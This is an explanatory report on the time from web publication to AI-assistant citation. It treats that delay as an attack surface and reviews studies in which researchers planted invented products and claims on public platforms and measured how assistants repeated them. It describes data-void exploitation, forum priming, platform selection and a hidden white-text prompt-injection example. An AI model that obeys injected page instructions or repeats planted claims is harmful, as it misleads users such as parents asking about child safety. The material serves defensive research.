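# Time from web publication to AI answer as an attack surface

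## How a new web page becomes part of an AI answer

A search-augmented assistant answers questions by searching the web and writing from the pages it finds. ChatGPT, Perplexity and the AI features of Google Search all work this way. Searching lets them answer questions about events that happened after their language model's training ended. It also gives strangers a way to influence the answers, because anyone can publish a page and an assistant may use it before any editor, moderator or fact-checker has looked at it.

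A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can feed something into it and change what it does. The open web is a large part of the attack surface of a search-augmented assistant. How easily an attacker can exploit it depends partly on publication-to-answer time, which is the time from a page going online to its first appearance in an assistant's answer, as a citation or as content. If this took months, people would have a fair chance to catch a false page before it reached an answer, but they mostly won't if it takes hours.

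### One blog post, step by step

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a nonexistent dietary supplement called Ulvexa. Suppose someone who wants to sell it publishes a blog post at nine on a Monday morning, claiming that Ulvexa is safe for children and helps them sleep. No other page on the web contains the name.

A post on the seller's own site is online at once. A blogging platform or forum may hold it for review, usually for minutes, as *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found on most of the platforms it tested. This review happens before the page is public, so it doesn't count towards publication-to-answer time.

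Next, a crawler (a program that downloads pages for a search engine) has to discover the post, because there is no central register of web pages. Google says its crawler finds new pages mainly through links on pages it has already visited, such as a blog's category page, or through a sitemap, a list of pages that the site owner submits. An algorithm then determines which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to download from each. Hours or days can pass before the crawler downloads the post. Google controls the schedule and does not accept payment for faster crawling, but the seller can submit a sitemap or choose a site that crawlers already visit often.

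The next step is to add the page to an index, the stored, searchable copy of web pages from which a search system draws its results. Before indexing the Ulvexa post, Google analyses its text, title and images, groups it with any pages that have similar content, and picks one page from the group as the representative. Ten copies of the post might therefore appear as a single entry in the results. Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl or index any given page, and it names low quality as a common obstacle. Indexing can also add a delay that the seller can do little about. There is also more than one index to get into. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, Google indexed the pages within two days of launch, but AI companies' crawlers didn't arrive until ten days after it.

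After that, nothing happens until somebody asks a question. Suppose a parent has seen Ulvexa praised in a forum and asks an AI assistant whether it is safe for a child. The remaining steps usually take seconds, or minutes for a long research task, and the companies that run the assistant and its search engine control nearly all of them.

The assistant first turns the question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after seeing the results, for something narrower, such as a named drug and a conference. Google's version, called query fan-out, turns a question about a weedy lawn into several simultaneous searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. *Agentic Large Language Models*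 (2026) describes a further technique, used by some systems, in which the model drafts a hypothetical answer and uses it as the search text. The seller has no access to this process, but "Ulvexa" is the only unusual word in the parent's question, so any sensible rewriting would probably keep it.

In the next step, retrieval, the assistant sends the queries to an index, which returns a list of candidate pages. The index may belong to a different company. OpenAI may send searches from its business and university customers to Microsoft's Bing, and the version of OpenAI's search tool that Microsoft offers on its Azure cloud also runs on Bing. Google's AI features use Google's own index, and a page outside it is not eligible to appear. For the ordinary ChatGPT website, Guerra and colleagues could not determine whether the results came from OpenAI's own search system, an outside one or a mixture.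 Separate ownership matters for defence because the company that writes the answer may have little control over how quickly new pages enter the index.

Reranking reorders the retrieved pages before the language model reads them, typically by scoring them for relevance and credibility. Very few pages get through the whole selection process. Guerra and colleagues found a log in ChatGPT's web interface that exposed its searches, and recorded it in September and October 2025 while running difficult research questions. ChatGPT sent several batches of queries, opened only a small share of the links that came back and cited fewer still. Their citation analysis covered 229 cited pages and 9,358 that ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite. The Ulvexa post has much less competition, since hardly any other page matches the query.

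Finally, the language model writes an answer from the selected passages and attaches links. Guerra and colleagues distinguish four outcomes for a page: cited (the answer includes its content and a link), used (the answer includes its content but no link), only listed among the sources, or absent. If a page is used without a link, any false claim taken from it is harder to trace.

### Stored index, live fetch and training data

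The stored index described above is one of three routes by which a page can reach an answer, and OpenAI runs a separate program for each. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results. ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question calls for it. GPTBot gathers text that OpenAI may use to train future models. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, sorts Anthropic's programs the same way in its *Bot reference*, into Claude-SearchBot, Claude-User and ClaudeBot.

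A live fetch can be almost immediate. If the parent pastes the address of the Ulvexa post into the question at five past nine, the assistant may open it then, even if the page isn't indexed. Without a pasted address, the assistant usually gets one from search results or a link on a page it has already opened. So a live fetch often depends on the index to find a page but reads the page's current text. An attacker who edits an old, well-indexed page could therefore skip the wait for discovery.

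Products differ in which of these two routes they allow. OpenAI's search tool for developers uses live access unless the developer turns it off. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, by default serves searches on its Bedrock service entirely from its own index and cache. OpenAI also sells some organisations a version of ChatGPT that searches only stored pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* guarantees no refresh time for any address and lists new pages among those likely to be missing. Relying on stored pages therefore delays a bad page, but the document warns that stored pages can still contain false information or malicious instructions.

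Training is far slower. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it answers. A new page can change them only if a developer collects it, keeps it in the dataset, trains a model on that dataset and releases the result, which usually takes months. So when an assistant repeats a claim a few hours after it was published, the claim must have come through an index or a live fetch. For older pages, the route can be hard to establish. Server logs don't always show it, because OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes when a site admits its search and training crawlers.

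### The interval that benefits an attacker

For a page that arrives through an index, publication-to-answer time is a sum:

*time to discovery and crawling + time to indexing + wait for a question that brings the page up + time to search and write*

The last term is tiny. The third depends on how often people ask the question, and an attacker can shorten it by getting people to ask. It also affects measurement, since a researcher who asks an assistant the question once a day cannot tell in which hour the page first appeared in an answer. If a user pastes the page's address and the assistant fetches it live, the first two terms are removed.

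The time it takes someone to correct or remove a false page is separate from the publication-to-answer time, and depends more on fact-checkers, moderators and site owners than on crawlers. The attacker gains from the gap between the two. If *A* is the publication-to-answer time and *C* is the time from publication until a correction or removal takes effect in the answers, the attacker has *C* − *A* of uncorrected answers, or none if the correction comes first. For example, if correction takes 72 hours and the publication-to-answer time is 48 hours, the Ulvexa seller gets 24 hours of uncorrected answers. If the publication-to-answer time falls to two hours, the seller gets 70 hours, even though the fact-checkers are working as fast as before.

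*C* can also be longer than it looks. Deleting the page may not be enough, because an index can keep a stored copy, and Liu and colleagues saw assistants still citing posts that the researchers had already deleted. A fact-check published elsewhere is also a new web page, so it has to be discovered, indexed and reranked before it can influence an answer.

### What the attacker needs

According to Liu and colleagues, a publisher needs very little access to get content into an AI answer. Their minimal publisher can register accounts on public platforms, post through the normal interface and question the assistant like any other user, but has no access to the index, the reranking system, the model's weights or its training data. A better-equipped version, which they found among commercial services, also uses aged accounts, coordinated posting and fake engagement. Much of the earlier research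 on corrupting retrieval systems made the far stronger assumption that an attacker could write directly into the collection of documents being searched.

An attacker with this access can try two different things. The attacker can present a false claim as ordinary evidence. The Ulvexa post might describe an invented clinical trial, quote an invented paediatrician and give a precise-looking percentage. The attacker can also try prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the AI in the page's text, often hidden from human readers. For example, the attacker might use white text on a white background to instruct any AI system that opens the post to recommend Ulvexa and leave out side effects.

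An injected instruction fails if it is lost when text is extracted from the page, or if the model doesn't follow it, and developers train their models not to. It also looks odd, so a filter can search for it. A false claim needs only to look relevant and believable, because the system is designed to rely on text that does. A false trial result is hard to tell from a true one without checking it against other evidence.

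Either kind of attacker can use techniques from generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI answers cite or repeat it. Most of its users are ordinary businesses that want customers. Guerra and colleagues compared pages that ChatGPT did and did not retrieve for the research questions mentioned above. Accurate technical vocabulary was associated with 2.26 times the odds of retrieval, the presence of statistics with 2.11 times, and fluent prose with lower odds. These are correlations across existing pages, so they don't show that adding a statistic to a given page would help it. Google tells site owners that many GEO tricks are ineffective in its search and that they don't need to write in any special way for AI.

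### Data voids and the preference for fresh pages

The seller's best decision was to choose the name Ulvexa, because a post about it has no other pages to compete with. A post claiming that vitamin D cures insomnia would have to compete with health agencies, hospitals and decades of research. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term "data void" for search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The term now covers any search topic with so little reliable material that a single new page can dominate the results.

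The void helps an attacker only if people search for Ulvexa, and the forum prompts them to do so. Someone in a parents' group writes that nothing else worked for their child and urges others to look Ulvexa up, a step Guerra and colleagues call priming. Parents who then search for it feel they are investigating independently. A parent who asks more generally which supplements are safe for children would probably never see the post.

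Guerra and colleagues list five strategies, taken from Golebiewski and boyd. Attackers can coin a word, revive terms that reliable writers have abandoned, give a familiar concept an unfamiliar name, or plant material for conspiratorial questions that reliable sites have never addressed. The fifth strategy, exploiting breaking news, depends most on speed. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims that left-wing groups were responsible went online before any official account and appeared in searches for the town's name. This kind of void closes once reporters publish, so a page that takes a week to reach an AI answer arrives too late to exploit it.

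Search systems and models tend to favour pages that are, or appear to be, recent. This freshness preference makes new pages even more competitive. It exists for good reason, since someone asking about an election result or a software update wants this week's page. The preference can enter at more than one step, through the search engine's ranking or through the rewritten query. In OpenAI's CCR8 example, the user asked for "the latest" and ChatGPT put the year into the search. A page can appear more recent than it is, because its author writes the date printed on it.

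### Warning signs that an answer can hide

A parent who typed "Ulvexa" into a conventional search engine might see one blog on an unfamiliar site, a forum thread and some results for similarly spelled products, with no health agency or pharmacy anywhere. Many people would find that suspicious. An assistant can turn the same sparse results into a confident paragraph with a citation or two, much like the paragraph it would write about a well-studied medicine. Guerra and colleagues argue that this makes a data void more dangerous in an assistant than in a search engine.

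Readers can still find some of the information by opening the links, and OpenAI advises users to check when a source was published and whether it supports the answer. An assistant can also state that it found only one source, but in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, about three quarters of the answers that cited or used a planted page carried no warning. The studies that Guerra and colleagues review disagree about whether AI answers are less safe overall than search results. On a well-covered topic, an assistant that discards spam and reads the better pages may well serve people better than a raw list of search results, but for Ulvexa there are no better pages to read.

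## Crawler logs and citation tracking: how long new pages take

When an AI assistant has to find a new page through an index, the page's first citation tends to take days or weeks, and some pages are never cited. Most figures for this delay come from firms that sell help with getting clients' pages into AI answers. These firms benefit if clients believe the delay is short and good advice can shorten it further. The companies that run the crawlers and indexes must know far more, but their public documentation contains few numbers.

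### What the operators publish

OpenAI's crawler documentation gives no figure for how long its search systems take to add a new page. The only time it gives is for changes to a site's robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may read. OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to those changes. It also says that visits by ChatGPT-User, its live fetcher, don't determine whether a page may appear in search, so pasting an address into ChatGPT is not a documented way to get the page indexed.

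Google tells site owners that crawling can take a few days to a few weeks. Owners can request a crawl, but Google limits the number of requests, and repeating one doesn't speed it up. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, Google indexed the more visible pages within 48 hours, so its estimate is cautious. Cloudflare lists both a search crawler, PerplexityBot, and a live fetcher, Perplexity-User, for Perplexity.

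Microsoft promotes IndexNow, a faster way to announce new pages. A website notifies the search engine when it adds, changes or deletes a page, so the search engine doesn't have to discover the change on its next visit. In *Keeping Content Discoverable with Sitemaps in AI Powered Search*, Canel and Madhavan recommend IndexNow to site owners who want fresh pages in AI search. They describe the notification as instant, but the later steps are not. The presentation *IndexNow* shows the search engine receiving the message, deciding whether to crawl, and passing the news to partners such as Bing, Yandex and Naver. Google is not among the partners shown.

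Bing also supplies search results for grounding AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) quotes a new introduction that includes these results and Microsoft's assistant Copilot in the guidelines' scope. An attacker with a website can use IndexNow as easily as an honest publisher can.

### Live fetching can take minutes, but copies linger

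In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues measured live fetching between September and November 2026. They put new pages containing unguessable codes on two domains they controlled, then gave the addresses to the developer search interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. All three returned the codes from a plain web page. Each request had a five-minute limit, so a page with no history in any search engine could reach an answer within minutes.

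A "live" answer may come from a stored copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question about the same address. When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI started giving the new text after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more. They also asked every 45 minutes, for about three days, about public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's typically lagged by about an hour, xAI's by about eight hours and Anthropic's by about eleven.

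These delays can slow an attacker who adds a false claim to an old page, but they also slow its correction. If a site owner removes the claim at noon, an assistant that stored the page at 11:55 may repeat it until the next day.

### Profound's 6.81 days

The best-known figure for pages that assistants have to find themselves comes from Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. Josh Blyskal of Profound reported on LinkedIn on 11 May 2026 that the typical page got its first citation after 6.81 days, and that 90% had one by about day 37. The sample was about 900 newly published marketing pages, observed in ChatGPT and Claude logs over roughly 60 days from March to May.

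Known & Cited's *AI cites you in 6.81 days, if everything else is already working* took this to mean that assistants cite 90% of all new marketing pages within 37 days. It told PR teams that a page still missing from AI answers by then has something wrong with it. The newsletter Ephemeral pointed out that this was a mistake, because the sample contained only pages that ChatGPT or Claude had cited at least once. Blyskal's figures therefore don't show what share of new pages were never cited. A page may go uncited because its site blocks crawlers or its text is poor, but also because other sources are stronger or nobody asked a relevant question.

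Suppose a firm publishes 100 pages, and ChatGPT or Claude eventually cites 60 of them. If those 60 follow Profound's timing, 30 are cited within about a week and 54 within 37 days. A tracker that counts only the 60 cited pages will show 50% cited within about a week and 90% within 37 days. The correct figures for all 100 pages are 30% and 54%.

In general, if *p* is the share of new pages that ever get a citation and *F(t)* is the share of those pages that have one by day *t*, then the share of all new pages with a citation by day *t* is *p* × *F(t)*. Profound published points on *F* but not *p*, and its figures would be identical in every row of this table:

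| Pages ever cited, out of 100 | With a citation by day 7 | With a citation by day 37 | When half of the 100 have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 90 | About day 7 |
| 60 | 30 | 54 | Between days 7 and 37 |
| 40 | 20 | 36 | Never |

The short observation window may bias the result in the same direction. If Profound drew the new pages and their first citations from the same 60 days, a page published on day 50 could enter the sample only if it was cited within ten days, and pages that took longer would be excluded.

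Profound's figure is still useful for pages that succeed, and an attacker may need only one success. If 30% of new pages got a citation within a week, and each page's chances were independent, an attacker who published ten would have a 97% chance of at least one citation in that time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). In practice the chances are correlated, because a search engine that rejects one page on a poor site will often reject others there too. Marketing pages on established company sites also probably get cited more easily than pages on an attacker's new domain. Even so, the typical delay can overstate how long an attack takes when the attacker publishes many pages.

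### Google AI Overviews and a new domain

A smaller study, Ho's *Time-to-first-citation* (2026), does report uncited pages. Ho tracked new pages on 19 websites belonging to clients of a search-optimization business, running 60 commercial queries per client twice a day and recording which pages appeared as sources in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google Search. Ho reports a median delay to first citation of 11 days and a 90th percentile of 41 days, with about 18% of pages still uncited after 90 days.

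Ho left about a third of all new pages out of the 18% calculation because none of the queries covered their subject. Among the pages that were never cited, about 40% targeted queries for which Google showed no AI Overview, so there was no AI answer in which they could appear.

Ho's median of 11 days also can't be right, because only 41% of pages had a citation within 14 days. The median would be about 14 days among the 82% of pages that were eventually cited, and longer among all pages. The 90-day observation period isn't possible either, because the article is dated 4 May and describes pages from April 2026, which allows at most 33 days. The study is weak evidence for a delay of a couple of weeks and shouldn't be used to support much else.

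Ho's claim about IndexNow needs similar caution. Pages submitted within five minutes of publication had a median delay of 6 days, against 19 for pages that crawlers found on their own. But AI Overviews use Google's index, and Google isn't among the IndexNow partners in Microsoft's presentation. The difference may arise because sites that submit pages promptly are better run. Ho's result for links has a more plausible mechanism, since Google's crawler follows links. The median was 7 days for pages with a link from a recently cited page on the same site, and 18 for pages whose only internal links came from pages that had never been cited.

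In *What Happens When You Launch a Website Without Google or Bing?*, Yesilyurt (2025) published six meaningless AI-generated posts on a new domain on 8 July 2025, without registering the site with Google's tools for site owners. Yesilyurt did use IndexNow, which notifies Bing, so the title slightly overstates the site's isolation. After three days, neither search engine had indexed any pages. On 18 July, Google listed three pages and Bing one or two, and ChatGPT showed three among its sources.

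The site therefore reached ChatGPT within ten days, with no useful content and no links from famous sites. ChatGPT's descriptions of the pages matched Google's, so they may have come through Google, but Yesilyurt declined to conclude this from a single site. The timing is consistent with a later test by Liu and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's citations of planted posts built up around days 3 to 5.

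### New pages and new dates

*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a median age of 5.1 months for the pages Claude cites and 8.0 months for those ChatGPT cites. These medians can exceed the delay before a new page's first citation, because an assistant may cite a page in its first week and keep citing it for years, which raises the median.

The age of cited pages also depends on how time-sensitive the question is. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), 61% of the cited pages with a known date were less than about a month old for highly time-sensitive questions, compared with 32% across the whole dataset. This favors attackers who publish new pages about breaking news.

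Many pages that look new are old pages with a recent update. *Study* (2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, examined pages that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited between March and June 2026 in answers relevant to four brands. Of the 4,124 pages for which Seer could read both a publication date and an update date, 72% were updated within the previous year, but only 42% were first published in that time.

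Seer's data can't establish its claim that assistants reward updating, because the study covered only pages with at least three citations and had no uncited pages for comparison. Seer also took the dates from page code, sitemaps and server headers, which site owners control, so an "update" might be a thorough revision or just a new date. Laboratory tests that change only the date are better evidence of a preference for newer dates.

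The distinction between publication date and update date affects how to measure the time an attack takes. If someone inserts a false claim into a ten-year-old page, the delay should be measured from the edit, and the attacker has to wait only for a crawler to return or a stored copy to expire. A tracker that measures from the original publication date would miss this attack, while one that measures from the latest update would not distinguish it from a new page.

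### From a crawler's visit to a repeated claim

*I Built a 60,000 Page AI Website* (2026) describes a site that GPTBot began crawling within minutes of launch, making more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. But GPTBot collects training data, and the search crawlers visited far less often. In a three-hour sample, GPTBot made over 5,200 requests, while OpenAI's search crawler made 94 and Google's made 11. The presentation *Feeding the Crawlers* reports an even larger gap on a site built to attract bots, with 150.7 million requests from GPTBot and 170,080 from OpenAI's search crawler. A GPTBot visit is therefore poor evidence that a page is in search, although it might help the page get there, because OpenAI can use one crawl for both training and search.

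In the closest academic study of new sites, *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), Seiden, Kim and colleagues set up 20 new domains and gave each visiting crawler a different version of the text, with its own invented names and numbers. They submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave and waited two months before questioning 22 chatbots. Eighteen returned text from the sites. Ten of those, including Perplexity, returned versions served to search engines' crawlers. Perplexity used Google's version as well as its own. An assistant can therefore get a page as soon as an outside search engine has it, even if the assistant's own crawler never visits. The study didn't measure speed, and its two-month wait gives only an upper limit on the delay, but questioning the same chatbots daily could measure it.

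Network operators can count crawler traffic across many sites, but total traffic doesn't show how long a new page waits for its first crawler visit. Cloudflare data cited by Chen and colleagues show that page fetches triggered by users' questions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. To measure the delay from such logs, an operator would have to compare each page's publication time with the time of its first visit from a search crawler.

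A site owner would still need to check the logs. Search Engine Journal warns that other programs use Google's crawler name, so a visit labelled Googlebot may not come from Google. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks, so a site owner could easily mistake it for human visitors. An assistant can also answer later questions from a stored copy without contacting the site again, which leaves no trace in the logs.

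A genuine visit doesn't prove that the page influenced an answer either. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded test files in formats such as Markdown and CSV and then rejected them as unsupported. Even after it had fetched an updated page, about 60% of follow-up answers still gave the old text. Profound's figure may be affected by this problem, because accounts of the study describe citations by "agents" in logs. If Profound counted a visit by an assistant's fetcher as a citation, the 6.81 days measure the time until an assistant first opened the page, not until a user saw a link to it.

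Citation trackers avoid that problem by looking at the answers. Microsoft Bing (2026) introduced a report that shows site owners which of their pages Copilot and Bing's AI summaries cite, and how this changes over time. However, many cited pages don't reappear. Foundation's *The 11-Day Lease* reports data from Writesonic, another company in the AI visibility business, in which 44% of cited pages appeared exactly once. An attacker whose page appears once has reached far fewer people than one whose page stays in the answers for a month.

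A link also doesn't show that the assistant repeated the page's claim. The assistant might have used the page for a harmless detail or cited it to reject the claim. Trackers can miss cases where an assistant repeats a claim without linking to the page. In the data behind *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), 31% of ChatGPT's answers and 96% of Perplexity's had no citation. Some of those answers may not have used the web, and counting links can't distinguish them from answers that did. To time the spread of a claim, a researcher has to read the answers and look for a marker, an invented name or number that appears on no other page.

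## Field experiment: posts planted on public platforms

In spring 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether assistants repeat false claims from new posts. They posted about invented subjects from ordinary accounts on public websites and questioned ten assistants about them every day. Four serve mainly English-speaking users: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and xAI's Grok. The other six are Chinese: Doubao (ByteDance), Wenxin (Baidu), Yuanbao (Tencent), Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot) and DeepSeek.

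### Which sites the assistants cite

To decide where to post, the team first put 120 questions to each assistant in March 2026, split equally among products, technical documentation, news, and opinion or experience. About half the questions were in Chinese. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok averaged 52 citations per question and Qwen fewer than seven.

A few sites get a large share of these citations. Wenxin's 20 most-cited domains received 70.8% of its citations, while DeepSeek's received 20.5%. The most-cited domains differ between assistants, and on average two assistants had only six or seven of their top 20 in common. Reddit ranked first for Google and Grok, YouTube for Perplexity, and Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing service, for Wenxin. Some assistants also cite their owners' sites heavily. ByteDance's domains received 25.9% of Doubao's citations, 13.5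 times their share of the other assistants' citations. An attacker therefore has to choose which assistant to target before choosing where to post.

The choice of platform can go out of date quickly. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes data from the analytics company Promptwatch in which Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from an average of 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Citations also vary by interface. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* found that the app and website versions of the same assistant shared only about half of their cited domains. But an attacker can easily repeat the exercise, since the Fudan team needed at most a day per assistant.

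### How easily a new account can post

In April the team tested 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently or widely cited domains. They tried to register three accounts on each platform and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both registration and posting. Most required only a phone number or an email address. Review took minutes or caused no visible delay on 18 of the 22.

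Some heavily cited sites were much harder to post on. Reddit required karma, the points users earn when others approve of their contributions, and its communities were strict about deleting posts. Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform and Doubao's most-cited source, required at least 1,000 followers and a record of attracting readers. Yahoo accepted only partner media. Still, ordinary users could publish on an average of 8.2 of each assistant's ten most-cited domains. That figure counts the sites open to ordinary users, not the cited pages they wrote. A YouTube citation, for example, may lead to a national broadcaster's channel.

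Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the citation-governance gap. Assistants keep using certain sites as evidence, but the people who moderate those sites don't check whether the posts are good evidence. A moderator at a blogging platform looks for spam and banned material, and has no reason to investigate whether a new fuel-tank technology works. The assistant then presents the post as a source. Usually the platform and the assistant belong to different companies, and neither is responsible for the whole path from post to answer. But Baidu owns both Wenxin and Baijiahao, so separate ownership can't be the whole explanation.

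### Markers and the check for earlier material

The main invented subject was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". According to the posts, a white paper from a nonexistent institute, SOFDI, had found that the protocol cut cavitation (the formation of vapour bubbles) in fuel tanks by 94.7%. The institute's name, the white paper's number and the percentage were markers. If an assistant later gave the 94.7% figure for the protocol, it had almost certainly got it from the planted posts.

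This works only if nothing similar existed beforehand. Before publishing, the team asked all ten assistants about each invented subject, and two researchers judged whether each reply contained at least one specific factual claim about it. The team called the share of replies that did the "prior knowledge density" and required it to be below 0.05. One such reply out of ten would give 0.1, so a subject passed only if no assistant made a specific claim about it. The check also screens out names that prompt an assistant to make something up. For subjects that people already discuss widely, the team applied the check only to the markers. They also searched for the markers with ordinary web search.

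The study has two main measures:

- The *cite rate* is the share of answers that link to at least one planted post.
- The *marker appearance rate* is the share of answers whose text contains at least one marker, with or without a link.

Neither measures whether a reader would believe the claim. An answer that mentioned the 94.7% but questioned it would still count towards the marker appearance rate.

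### The first seven days

The team posted 27 articles, covering three subjects on each of nine platforms. ChatGPT drafted the articles and the team edited them. Each had subheadings, a question-and-answer section and at least three signs of authority, such as statistics or attributed quotations. The results therefore apply to pages written to attract citations, and a casual forum comment might do worse. The team then asked each assistant five questions a day about each subject.

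Eight of the ten assistants cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol posts within seven days. Qwen and DeepSeek did not.

Across all three subjects, 176 of 1,004 answers cited a planted post, a cite rate of 17.5%. Markers appeared in 75 answers, or 7.5%. Liu and colleagues also give much higher cite rates, including 62.9% for the invented protocol, which count answers only from the day an assistant first cited a post on that subject. This method also excludes every answer from assistants that never cited one. The same 176 citing answers are then divided by 375 instead of 1,004, which raises the overall rate from 17.5% to 47%.

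The 17.5% is the rate an attacker can expect over the first week as a whole, including the wait and the failures. The higher rates measure how often a post comes up once an assistant has started to use it. They help estimate exposure after a successful attack, but they can't serve as success rates because, like Profound's figures, they leave out the failures.

The table shows results for the invented protocol. The day of first citation is calculated from the number of answers behind each rate. At five questions a day, 35 answers cover all seven days, which puts the first citation on day 1, and 20 answers cover the last four days, which puts it on day 4.

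| Assistant | First citation | Cite rate from then on | Marker appearance rate from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Day 1 | 93.7% | 53.3% |
| Doubao | Day 1 | 85.7% | 65.7% |
| Google | Day 1 | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | Day 1 | 37.1% | 0% |
| Wenxin | Day 3 | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| Kimi | Day 4 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| ChatGPT | Day 4 | 35.0% | 10.0% |
| Yuanbao | Day 7 | 100% (only five answers) | 0% |
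| Qwen, DeepSeek | None within seven days | – | – |

An AI service can cite a planted post quickly without repeating its false claim. Perplexity linked to the posts from the first day but never repeated a marker. Wenxin started linking to them two days later and repeated a marker in about half of its answers, which made it the better target for an attacker who wants the claim to appear in the answer itself.

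### Opinions, products and ten more inventions

Assistants cited the planted posts on the other two subjects much less often. One subject was an existing debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Those posts cited an invented report in which AI tools completed 91.3% of junior developers' former tasks. The other subject was an invented ergonomic keyboard. Only three assistants cited the posts on each subject. From the first citation on, the cite rate was 18.8% for the debate and 36.4% for the keyboard, and the marker appearance rates were 3.5% and 4.7%, respectively. If the 1,004 answers were split about evenly among the three subjects, the cite rates for the whole week were roughly 39% for the protocol, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the debate.

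It isn't surprising that an assistant with plenty of existing articles about programmers' jobs would often ignore a new one. The keyboard result is more surprising, because the keyboard was just as fictional as the protocol. People shopping for a keyboard probably describe what they need, so real keyboards also fit the question. Liu and colleagues note that the three subjects differed in novelty, competition and type of question all at once, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

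The team then tried ten more invented subjects, including a late-night soymilk stall, a theme park, a toy and a photography project. They published only three posts per subject, one each on the portal Sohu, YouTube and the programmers' site CSDN, and asked three questions a day for a week. For nine of the ten subjects, at least one answer cited a post or contained a marker. Of all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. The assistants first cited posts about four subjects on day 1 and about another five on day 2.

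The photography project was cited most often, by eight assistants and in 58.1% of answers. No assistant cited the aroma storage box, apparently because they misread its name or changed it. DeepSeek again cited no posts.

The 32.4% is probably the study's best estimate of what a small campaign on an empty subject can achieve, because it includes the failed subject and the days before the first citation. It may still be somewhat high, since the team picked the three sites that worked best in the earlier test. The nine-out-of-ten result reflects a low threshold, because a subject needed only one citation or marker in 210 answers to count as a success.

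### Fifteen days and a deletion

For the original three subjects, the daily questions continued until day 15. Doubao first cited the protocol posts on day 1 and was citing them 34 times a day by day 10. With five answers a day, this is about seven planted links per answer, out of nine posts the team had published on the subject. A reader could easily have mistaken them for seven independent sources. ChatGPT and Wenxin built up more slowly, around days 3 to 5, and Yuanbao took more than five days to cite anything.

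How quickly an assistant cited the posts also depended on their subject. Qwen never cited the protocol in the 15 days, yet cited both the opinion posts and the keyboard posts on day 1. A defender who tested Qwen only with the protocol would have wrongly concluded that it was safe from this kind of attack.

After asking the questions on day 11, the researchers deleted all the posts. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao still cited the protocol posts on days 12 to 15, and several other assistants continued at a low level. Citations of the opinion posts had stopped by day 12. Citations of the keyboard posts came from Qwen before the deletion and from Yuanbao and Doubao afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistants were using stored copies or an index that did not yet reflect the deletions.

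For the protocol, Doubao kept citing the posts for at least four days after they were deleted. The full delay before the removal took effect could be much longer, because the citations were still appearing when the daily questions ended. Deletion can even make matters worse for readers who follow the link to check the claim, because the page is gone.

### Choosing a site and posting more often

To test whether the choice of site matters, the team wrote pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims. One might praise a town's cheap meals, while the other might warn about its pollution. The researchers put one on a site the assistants had often cited in March and the other on a site the assistants had rarely or never cited.

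The article on the often-cited site produced the first citation or marker in all five pairs. The researchers then added more posts on the less-cited sites. In the best case, an assistant picked one up after 20 posts. In the worst, no assistant cited any of the 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site within a week.

A week may have been too short for the WordPress site, since Yesilyurt's new domain took up to ten days to reach ChatGPT. So the test shows only that a self-hosted site is slower, not that it can't work. The figure of 20 posts doesn't generalize either, since the destinations and indexing times also varied.

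In a separate test, the researchers published between one and 20 articles on Sohu about each of six invented devices, then asked ten assistants five questions about each device:

| Articles on Sohu | Citations in 50 answers | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

The device with 20 times as many articles received 5.3 times as many citations. But each row is a different device, and the researchers published the articles at different times, so the increase could partly reflect names that were easier to search for or pages that had longer to enter an index. The device with two articles received 37 more citations than the device with one, while the device with ten received only 19 more than the device with two, which suggests that these differences matter.

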